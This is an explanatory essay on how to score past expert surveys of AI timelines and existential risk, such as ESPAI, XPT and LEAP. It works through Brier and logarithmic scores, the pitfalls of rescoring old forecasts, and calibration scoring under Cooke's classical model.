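# Were expert panels on AI risk well calibrated? Scoring past forecasts and weighting experts

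## The panels, and what it means for a forecast to be well calibrated

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) ask researchers and forecasters when AI systems will reach particular abilities, and how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Such surveys date back to at least 1972, when the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years it would take machines to show adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that, of those who answered a further question in that poll about machines taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial. Larger panels followed from 2012 onward, and some of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

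One of these concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, asked a large panel what year an AI system would win a gold medal there. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute later reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the panel's domain experts, people with knowledge of the subject, had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, had given it 2.3%.

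One event can't establish that both groups were bad at forecasting. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance expects the event in about one of 43 such cases, and this might have been the one. Dozens of people were surprised, but all by the same medal, so their number doesn't make the evidence stronger. The experts put 3.7 times as much probability on what happened as the superforecasters did, so they did better on this question, though not well. Judging the forecasters themselves takes many more questions, a rule for combining the results, and some idea of who the forecasters were.

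### The panels

Müller and Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people and received 170 replies. The replies came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43), a pair of Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence (72), the Greek association of AI researchers (26) and a list of the 100 most cited authors in the field (29). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", and asked for the years by which respondents thought it would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The median answer for 50% was 2040. They also asked each person to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe.

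The pooled figure of 18% for existential catastrophe depends as much on who was invited and who replied as on expert opinion. Two-thirds of the replies came from the first two groups, whose members had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organize. Those groups gave average probabilities of 18% and 24%, compared with 6% for the Greek researchers and 8% for the most cited authors.

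AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tried to avoid this problem by surveying large numbers of researchers. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. The first two rounds went to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 people answered in 2016 and 738 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, of whom 2,778 replied.

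The survey's response rate was only 15%, and critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives two fairly good reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. And respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, 5%. A higher response rate among worried researchers is therefore unlikely to explain the 5% median, though other kinds of selection could still have affected it.

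Most ESPAI questions are about dates. In 2023 each respondent saw four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and gave three year-probability pairs for when each would become feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. They also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's "most professions at least as well as a typical human", so the ESPAI dates are not an update of theirs.

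The olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other global risks. (One of the institute's posts, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, swaps the two numbers. A reader commented under it that one of the medians came from 88 superforecasters, which is more than the 80 the post lists.) The superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments on short-run questions, mostly geopolitical. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that superforecasters made up about 1.5% of the 14,300 people who took part in a decade of that research.

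Taking part in the XPT involved much more work than answering a survey. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged the teams, and finally each team looked at what the others had concluded. At every stage, participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them. Everyone forecast the chance that AI, nuclear war and other causes would, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, or all of it. They also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organizers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had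 covered everything from public annoyance to extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though there was money for persuading others. Readers of the announcement noted from the full report that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing concern about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Differences between the two groups' forecasts in the XPT therefore partly reflect their different social circles.

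The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it into 2028. Each month it puts new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. The institute picked them for their standing; 54 of the 68 economists, for instance, are professors. The questions concern measurable things, such as the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, or the electricity that AI consumes. Because the panel stays together, LEAP should eventually produce a track record for each member, which the one-off surveys can't.

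AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to a general audience, ran the most modest of these exercises, an open online survey, around the start of 2025. A few hundred volunteers forecast scores on named benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the revenue of AI companies, and how many Americans would call AI the country's most important problem, all for the end of 2025. The volunteers don't represent any particular population, but every question had an answer within twelve months, which is a considerable advantage for scoring forecasts about AI.

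### Calibration and informativeness

A probability forecast attaches a number from 0 to 100% to a statement that will turn out true or false. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of percentages. In one early LEAP question, panelists predicted what percentage of their fellow panelists would, in 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the closest to reality. The institute at first reported the average answer for the rapid-progress scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability (a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may be 90% likely to win), and the institute changed its wording.

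For dates and quantities, forecasters usually give quantiles, which are values they think the truth will fall below with stated probabilities. Suppose an expert is forecasting the best score on some benchmark at the end of next year, and gives 40 as the 5% quantile, 60 as the 50% quantile and 80 as the 95% quantile. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the score will be under 40, an even chance that it will be under 60, and a 5% chance that it will be over 80. The XPT used the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for these questions.

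Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Events given a 20% chance, for example, should happen about one time in five. If an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 20 questions, about one true value should fall below her 5% quantile, nine between her 5% and 50% quantiles, nine between her 50% and 95% quantiles, and one above her 95% quantile. If six fall above her 95% quantile, her upper limits are too low.

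Calibration alone is not worth much, though. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 50 turn out "yes", and three people forecasting them:

- Ada says 50% to every question.
- Ben says 90% to 50 of them, and 45 of those happen. He says 10% to the other 50, and 5 of those happen.
- Cleo says 100% to 50 of them, and 35 of those happen. She says 0% to the other 50, and 15 of those happen.

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but nobody could plan with Ada's answers. Ben's are more informative, meaning narrower and more definite, whether or not they prove right. Cleo's are the most informative of all, but she is wrong three times in ten when she claims to be certain, so it would be risky to rely on them. The same trade-off applies to quantiles. An expert who always answers "somewhere between 2 and 98 on a scale of 100" will rarely be wrong but tells us little. Always answering "between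 59 and 61" is much more informative, but the true value may often fall outside that range.

### Two scores under which honesty pays

A good scoring rule must account for both qualities. The most common is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, averaged over the questions. Lower is better for both scores.

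| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (always 50%) | Yes | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ben (90% or 10%) | Yes | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Cleo (100% or 0%) | No | 0.30 | Infinite |

Cleo scores worse than Ada, who knew nothing. Under the logarithmic score, Cleo's penalty is infinite because she called some events impossible and they happened.

Both rules have a property that statisticians call being *proper*: a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than to state what she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Say she believes the probability is q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and costs her (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it doesn't and costs her p². Her expected score is

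q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right doesn't depend on what she reports. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting a probability higher or lower than she believes makes her expected score worse. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its slope to zero gives p = q again.

Many natural-looking scoring rules don't reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose the score were the gap between probability and outcome, without squaring, and lower scores were better. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 if she said 70% and 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do better by overstating her confidence. Even a proper rule can stop rewarding honesty if only first place wins a prize, since a risky forecast may then be the best way to win.

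The choice of score matters for forecasts of rare disasters, because the two scores diverge at extreme probabilities. For the olympiad medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, so the two forecasts look about equally bad. Their logarithmic scores, 3.77 and 2.45, are further apart. The contrast grows with smaller probabilities. If something happens after one person gave it one chance in a thousand and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are both almost 1, but the second person's logarithmic score is twice the first's.

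Published Brier scores can also differ because of the formula used. The original 1950 formula adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it gives a yes-or-no question twice the score it would get from counting only one gap. It is therefore safer to compare ratios of scores calculated the same way. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of ordinary tournament participants, so the superforecasters' pooled score was about a quarter lower.

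### Why engineers began to test their experts

Weather forecasters can score their forecasts every day, but the accidents that nuclear engineers worried about in the 1970s had hardly ever happened. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, therefore broke a reactor accident down into pump failures, valve failures and human errors, and combined their probabilities. It relied on engineers' estimates where operating records were insufficient. In 1978, a review group appointed by the commission concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error.

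Once such estimates fed into decisions about reactors, it mattered whether an engineer who claimed to be 90% sure was right nine times in ten. An analyst can check this as long as some of the questions have answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built a procedure around this check and called it the classical model. He adds seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, to the questions of real interest, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels from 17 years, on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to banking, with over 67,000 separate judgments.

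They distinguish three aims a panel can have, and the distinction fits the AI surveys well. A census gives a fair picture of what a community thinks. Political consensus gives each interested party its share of seats. In what they call rational consensus, a group agrees in advance on a method for producing a probability distribution, whatever the result turns out to be. For the method to count as scientific, they say, the data must be open to review, the experts' numbers must be tested against reality, the procedure must encourage honest answers, and nobody may prejudge the experts. ESPAI is plainly a census. Müller and Bostrom ran their poll to find out "what the distribution of opinions actually is", so it was a census too. Even an excellent census doesn't show whether the community is right, and much of the public argument over these surveys has failed to separate what experts think from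 whether they are right.

### What nobody can score

Nobody will be left to score a forecast of human extinction if extinction happens, and if it doesn't, the outcome will tell us very little about whose forecast was better. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If humanity is alive in 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of 1.03 in the superforecasters' favor. A single mathematics contest three years after the forecasts produced a ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favor.

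Very low probabilities cause problems even before forecasts are scored. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit good forecasts in this range, and that most of the evidence on forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and it is hard to say what reason a forecaster could have for choosing that number over one in ten thousand.

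The tournament's organizers expected this difficulty. Three months before the XPT opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcomes are hard to find. Their institute designed the XPT so that it could later compare accuracy on questions that resolve by 2024, by 2030 and by 2050. So far 38 of the 172 questions have known outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of which kinds of forecaster do best.

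Experts' scores on questions with known answers are useful here only if those questions are related closely enough to the ones that can't be scored. Cooke and Goossens give the example of a poison whose lethal dose has been measured in other species but not in humans. A toxicologist who predicts the measured doses badly has less claim to be believed about the human one. Cooke and Goossens also cite studies in which experts' performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance in their own field, so general knowledge questions are not a substitute. Where no relevant seed questions exist, they think the analyst should pursue one of the other aims instead of rational consensus. The AI panels fall somewhere between having relevant seed questions and having none. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well has shown a skill close to predicting when machines will be able to do a given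 job, but much further from predicting whether those machines will then kill anyone.

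## Turning old survey answers into a record that can be scored

The 2016 ESPAI is the oldest large source of seed questions about AI. Besides asking about the distant future, the researchers asked when each of 32 narrow tasks, from playing Angry Birds to writing a bestselling novel, would become feasible. Many of the predicted dates have passed, but the researchers did not design the questions for scoring. A scorer first has to list every question the panel answered, fix a cut-off date, define what counts as each event, decide from evidence which events happened, and convert the answers into probabilities at the cut-off date.

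Patrick Levermore (2023) did this for the research group Rethink Priorities in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be met by then, and he judged that 10 had been. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, and calculated that it would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times later and to 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that the experts were "in general pretty accurate". He also described the study as a quick blog post, and several results depend on choices that another scorer could reasonably have made differently.

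### Listing every question

The list has to come from the questionnaire, because lists that people assemble afterwards from memory or the press overrepresent bold predictions that something will happen. AI Impacts (2015) gives an example from a collection of public predictions about AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The compilers recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's prediction that none would.

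This kind of selection shifts the predicted dates. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median dates from surveys are roughly a decade later than those from public statements by similar people. Famous predictions are an even narrower selection. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five of them closely, which helps show how forecasters reason but can't give an error rate. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades such forecasts, acknowledges that its collection is a convenience sample. One sign of a bad list is that almost every entry says AI will do something by a certain date and hardly any say it won't.

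AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* lists every question in the 2016 survey. Levermore scored all 32 tasks but left out four occupations the survey also covered: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The panel thought machines were unlikely to be able to do any of these jobs better and more cheaply than people by 2022, and they couldn't. Adding the four to his calculation improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19, but only because they were easy questions.

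### Fixing a cut-off date

Levermore looked for milestones that AI systems had publicly met by February 2023. The survey's definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to do the work, so he reasoned that these milestones had been feasible by February 2022. That date was about 5.5 years after the survey, so he used the forecasts at 5.5 years.

His date mattered a lot because it fell three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scott Alexander graded the same 32 milestones later in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, which seems to be the only later rescoring. His judges ruled that ChatGPT was the first system to meet five of them. If they were right, a scorer who had stopped in October 2022 would have counted five milestones instead of 10. The panel had expected about eight, so the experts would have looked too optimistic about AI instead of about right.

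A scorer who knows the outcomes can choose a cut-off date that gives the answer she likes, so she should fix the date before judging anything. She should also repeat the calculation for other dates to see whether the verdict changes. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out a related problem with near misses in *Forecasting AI Progress*. A forecaster who thinks an event will probably happen by July 7 gets a bad score if it happens on July 14, even though she was only a week out. They avoid this by fitting a curve to each person's answers, which gives a probability for every date. A scorer can then calculate the Brier score at many cut-off dates and average the results, so that a short delay has little effect on the average score.

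### Writing down what counts as the event

A task may be feasible even if nobody has done it, because perhaps nobody has tried. Levermore counted only milestones that someone had publicly met. He acknowledged that his count was therefore probably too low, which makes the experts look more overoptimistic than they were.

Angry Birds is the most awkward case. The researchers' median answers gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players within four years and a 90% chance within six. It still hadn't happened in 2023, though leading laboratories probably didn't make it a priority. Four milestones with at least an even chance by Levermore's cut-off remained unmet. Three were video game milestones (Angry Birds, StarCraft 2, and learning Atari games within 20 minutes), and the fourth was folding laundry. The game milestones may have been missed because the laboratories had lost interest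 in games, or because the games were harder than the experts thought.

Zhang and colleagues changed the wording for their 2019 survey to ask when each milestone would be achieved and made public. This is much easier to judge, but it is a different question, because the forecaster now has to guess what companies will want to build and publish.

Other phrases in the 2016 questions, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives in full, are also ambiguous. For StarCraft, a system had to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, which could mean leading professionals or only the best player in the world. For programming, it had to write a simple sorting program when "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. The language models that could do this had been trained on many such programs. Levermore still accepted them, interpreting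 "given" as referring to what the system receives when someone uses it.

A forecast can be hard to score even for the person who wrote it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits one of its author's ten forecasts for 2026, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecast seemed clearly wrong, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. Before looking at any AI system, a scorer should write down whose performance the system must match, under what conditions, and what evidence she will accept. If two readings still seem fair, she can calculate the score under both.

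### Judging the outcomes

Anyone who judges an old forecast knows what happened next, and that knowledge affects their judgment more than they realize. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the text. People rated an ending as more likely if he had told them it was the real one, even when it wasn't. They were largely unaware of the effect. With Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff asked students to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their forecasts. If students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

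The second experiment is a good reason to score only written answers and never to ask panelists afterwards what they predicted or meant. The first is a reason to distrust the judge. Once a chatbot can write a passable history essay, a judge can easily feel that this is obviously what the question meant, or that it must have meant something harder. It helps to have several judges who work separately and don't know what the panel forecast. If they often disagree, the rules were too loose.

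Levermore changed his mind about two milestones after readers challenged him. He decided that AI had not met the StarCraft milestone after all, and that it had met another, explaining a computer's moves in a game to a layperson. The count stayed at 10, but the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. (The 0.26 for later forecasts seems to be left over from the old judgments, since the body of his revised text has 0.27.)

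The StarCraft change had no effect on the score because Levermore treated the panel's forecast for it as 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The whole increase came from the other milestone, for which the panel's forecast counted as 10%. Its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81, and dividing the difference by 32 gives 0.025.

More changes like this would not be surprising. Alexander judged that AI had met another of the 10% milestones, the high-school history essay, in 2023. Counting it would bring Levermore's score to 0.24, and one more reversal like it would make the experts score worse than someone who always said 50%. Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones met was seven to 15, which allows for several such changes. Alexander is also inconsistent about two milestones, listing transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video as done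 when he grades the 2016 panel but not when he grades the 2022 panel.

### Converting answers to probabilities

Levermore used only the respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. For writing a simple sorting program, their median answers were 3, 10 and 20 years. To get a probability at 5.5 years, Levermore rounded down to the last of these probabilities reached by then, which gives 10%. A straight line between the first two points gives 24%.

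He suspected that rounding down was unfair to the experts. It helped them on some tasks and hurt them on others. With straight lines for all 32 tasks, the expected number of milestones is 9.2, close to the nine he had estimated by eye, and the Brier score is 0.22. (His result for sooner forecasts is less secure. Dividing the published medians by 1.5 and rounding as he describes gives about 0.25 instead of 0.29, though he may have used some further rule.)

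A more serious problem is that 0.21 isn't an impressive score here. Ten of the 32 milestones happened, so someone who gave every one of them 31% would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known to pick 31%, and the experts deserve some credit for getting the overall pace about right. But knowing which milestones would be reached first contributed very little to their score. Levermore thought it did contribute, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones. He did this only once, though, and the average over all possible reassignments, using his rounded forecasts, is 0.27. About one in nine reassignments scores at least as well as the real forecasts. With only 32 questions, the standard error of the score is about 0.05, and it is larger if the outcomes are linked, as the five that came with ChatGPT were.

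The other half of the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Their ten-year answers came due in mid-2026 and need no conversion. The median probabilities add up to about 13 expected milestones out of 32. The group that gave years instead of probabilities put the even-odds date within ten years for 28 of the tasks, and straight lines through its answers imply about 18 milestones in that time. The wording of the question changed the panel's expectation by about five milestones, so a scorer has to say which group she scored or how she combined the two.

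Researchers have also combined individual forecasts in different ways. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a two-parameter gamma curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of each parameter, which produces a steeper curve. For human-level AI, the two methods give nearly the same 50% year but different probabilities for years well before and after it. A cut-off only a few years after a survey often falls well before the 50% year, so the choice of method can affect the score. Both methods also assume that the event is certain to happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe.

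### Scoring the median and scoring individuals

Levermore scored the panel's median answers. A good result for the median doesn't mean that the typical member did well, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For averages, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the members of a panel give probabilities pᵢ, with average p̄, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

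average of (pᵢ − x)² = (p̄ − x)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The left side is the members' average Brier score. The first term on the right is the score of the averaged forecast, and the second is the variance of the members' answers. Suppose one expert gives 10%, another gives 70%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.09, an average of 0.45. The averaged forecast of 40% scores 0.36, and the difference of 0.09 is the variance. The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the members' average score, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. The median usually has a similar advantage, but this isn't guaranteed.

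The 2016 survey is usable as a record of the group's forecasts, but not for identifying which researchers to trust. Each researcher saw only four tasks, chosen at random from the 32, and some tasks had as few as 24 respondents. With four questions, a single lucky or unlucky answer can decide whether someone looks like a good forecaster. Researchers who got tasks that were easy to forecast would also score better than equally good colleagues who didn't.

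### Questions that are still open

Scoring only the events that have happened makes a panel's forecasts look too late. Suppose a panel gives each of 20 milestones a 25% chance of happening within five years and a 50% chance within ten. After five years, five of the 20 have happened, which is 25% and makes the panel perfectly calibrated so far. But any milestone reached by then must have come before its median date of year ten, so a newspaper could truthfully report that all five came earlier than the experts predicted.

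Leaving out the other 15 milestones also spoils the Brier score. Compare the panel with an enthusiast who gave every milestone a 90% chance within five years:

| Forecaster | Brier score on the five that happened | Brier score on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel (25%) | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Enthusiast (90%) | 0.01 | 0.61 |

A scorer should include every question, using the probability the panel gave for the cut-off date and counting "not yet" by that date as a 0. Scoring only the events that happened rewards whoever gave the highest probabilities, because the best possible forecast for those events is always 100%.

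For example, Alexander's essay includes a count of how many milestones had come before and after each panel's median dates. For the 2016 panel, he found six forecasts that were too late and six that were too early, and was impressed by the result. For the 2022 panel, he found that nine milestones had come earlier than expected and none later, and concluded that the new experts were much worse. But he was writing in 2023, and the earliest of their median dates was 2024, so none of the milestones could have been late yet.

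He had better evidence than this count. The 2022 panel had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, and if all 32 milestones had a 10% chance, we would expect only about three to arrive. But three of the nine had happened before the survey began, because Grace and colleagues repeat all 32 tasks in each round whether or not AI has already done them. For example, an AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the panel's median date for that milestone was 2027. Mistakes about what AI can already do belong in a separate list from the forecasts. Without those three, at least five surprises remain, and nearly all of them came with ChatGPT. The 2022 panel's forecasts were probably too slow, but the evidence for this is much weaker than a count of nine to nil makes it look.

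The same caution applies to the olympiad gold medal that the XPT's forecasters failed to expect. We can answer a question about what year something will happen as soon as it happens, so the first questions answered are mostly about things that came early. Forecasts that predicted progress too soon attract less notice, since they don't appear on lists of surprising AI achievements. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives an example from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the group published in 2025. The scenario predicted that by the middle of that year the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best actual score was 74.5%.

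### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The best-known attempt to grade older forecasts has nearly all of these problems. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 statements about AI that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. This is the same collection that is missing Kapor's side of the bet. The statements went back to 1950, and 95 of them addressed when AI would reach human level.

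Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave 50% probability, or the median for a group of experts. Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. About a third of the predictions (21 of the 62 by experts, and 13 of the 33 by non-experts) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs. They also found little support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

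Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, as they later agreed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at the prediction, in which one option was "expert authority". Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. When Armstrong sorted the people properly, the groups were small but their predictions differed. The share of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers working on general AI, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else.

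Reducing each statement to one year causes further problems. Someone who says AI will arrive "within about 100 years" gets a date 50 years earlier than someone who says "in about 100 years", though they may well mean nearly the same thing. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and statements about other subjects, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. It also recorded each date differently, as the year from which the person's statement implies that AI is more likely than not. The median moved from 2030 to 2037. Neither version contains enough probabilities to test anyone's calibration, but the predictions disagree so widely about the same event that many of them must be far wrong.

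Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala observed that these had much the same pattern of lead times as the others, and thought it likely that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. But human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the only predictions that could be scored by then were those that had named too early a date. A prediction of 2045, for example, was still open. Leaving out the open predictions therefore makes the experts' dates look too early, however good the other 80 predictions were. Leaving out open questions has the opposite effect on the ESPAI milestones, where it makes the experts' dates look too late.

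## Scoring a panel with Cooke's classical model

Levermore's Brier score of 0.21 doesn't show which panel members gave reliable forecasts. Cooke's classical model scores each expert's calibration and informativeness on the seed questions and converts the two scores into a weight. The model requires quantiles instead of yes-or-no probabilities, so every expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed and target question.

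### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst counts how many fell in each.

Suppose two invented experts, A and B, forecast the best AI scores on ten benchmarks a year ahead, with these results:

| Where the true value fell | Expected count | Expert A | Expert B |
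|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

A's counts are close to the expected ones. B's are not, because progress kept exceeding the upper bound. To measure the mismatch, Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, uses relative entropy:

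I = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

Here sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). An empty interval adds nothing. I is zero if the observed shares equal the expected ones, and it grows as they diverge. For A it is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.075,

and for B it is 1.219, nearly all of it from the six values in the top interval.

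We then multiply I by 2N, where N is the number of seeds, which gives 1.5 for A and 24.4 for B. If an expert's quantiles are right and the seeds are independent, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value, which is about 0.68 for A and 0.00002 for B.

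The score is a p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck alone. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give a simpler example that counts misses. If a calibrated expert answers ten seed questions, on average one true value will fall outside her ranges from the 5% to the 95% quantile. There is a 7% chance that three or more will fall outside, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more.

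B's very low score would not be unusual in a real panel. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies with about 320 experts, all with established reputations in their fields. About a third of the experts scored below 0.0001.

### A test of a hypothesis

The calibration score measures how well the evidence fits the hypothesis that each true value had the stated chance of falling in each interval, independently of the others. It doesn't measure how far the forecasts were from the truth. If B's 95% quantile for a benchmark was 32, a true value of 33 counts as one miss, and so does a true value of 90. A scorer who cares about the distance can use the quantile score instead. For a 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each point the true value is above it and 0.05 for each point below. B's penalty would then be 0.95 for a true value of 33 and about 55 for a true value of 90.

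An expert whose medians are closer to the truth can get a worse calibration score. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, imagine two experts who give the same 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for ten seeds, except that four of one expert's medians exactly equal the true values. A value equal to the median counts as falling below it, so the numbers of true values in her four interquantile ranges are 1, 6, 2 and 1, compared with 1, 4, 4 and 1 for her less accurate colleague. She scores 0.39 and her colleague scores 0.83.

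The score also depends on the number of seeds. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges are somewhat too narrow and contain only 80% of the true values, with 10% falling below and 10% above. With ten seeds she scores 0.83, the highest score possible with that number. With 100 seeds and the same shares she scores 0.03. Her forecasts are no worse, but 100 seeds provide enough evidence to show that they are overconfident. Scores from panels with different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable unless the analyst recalculates them all using the smallest of those numbers.

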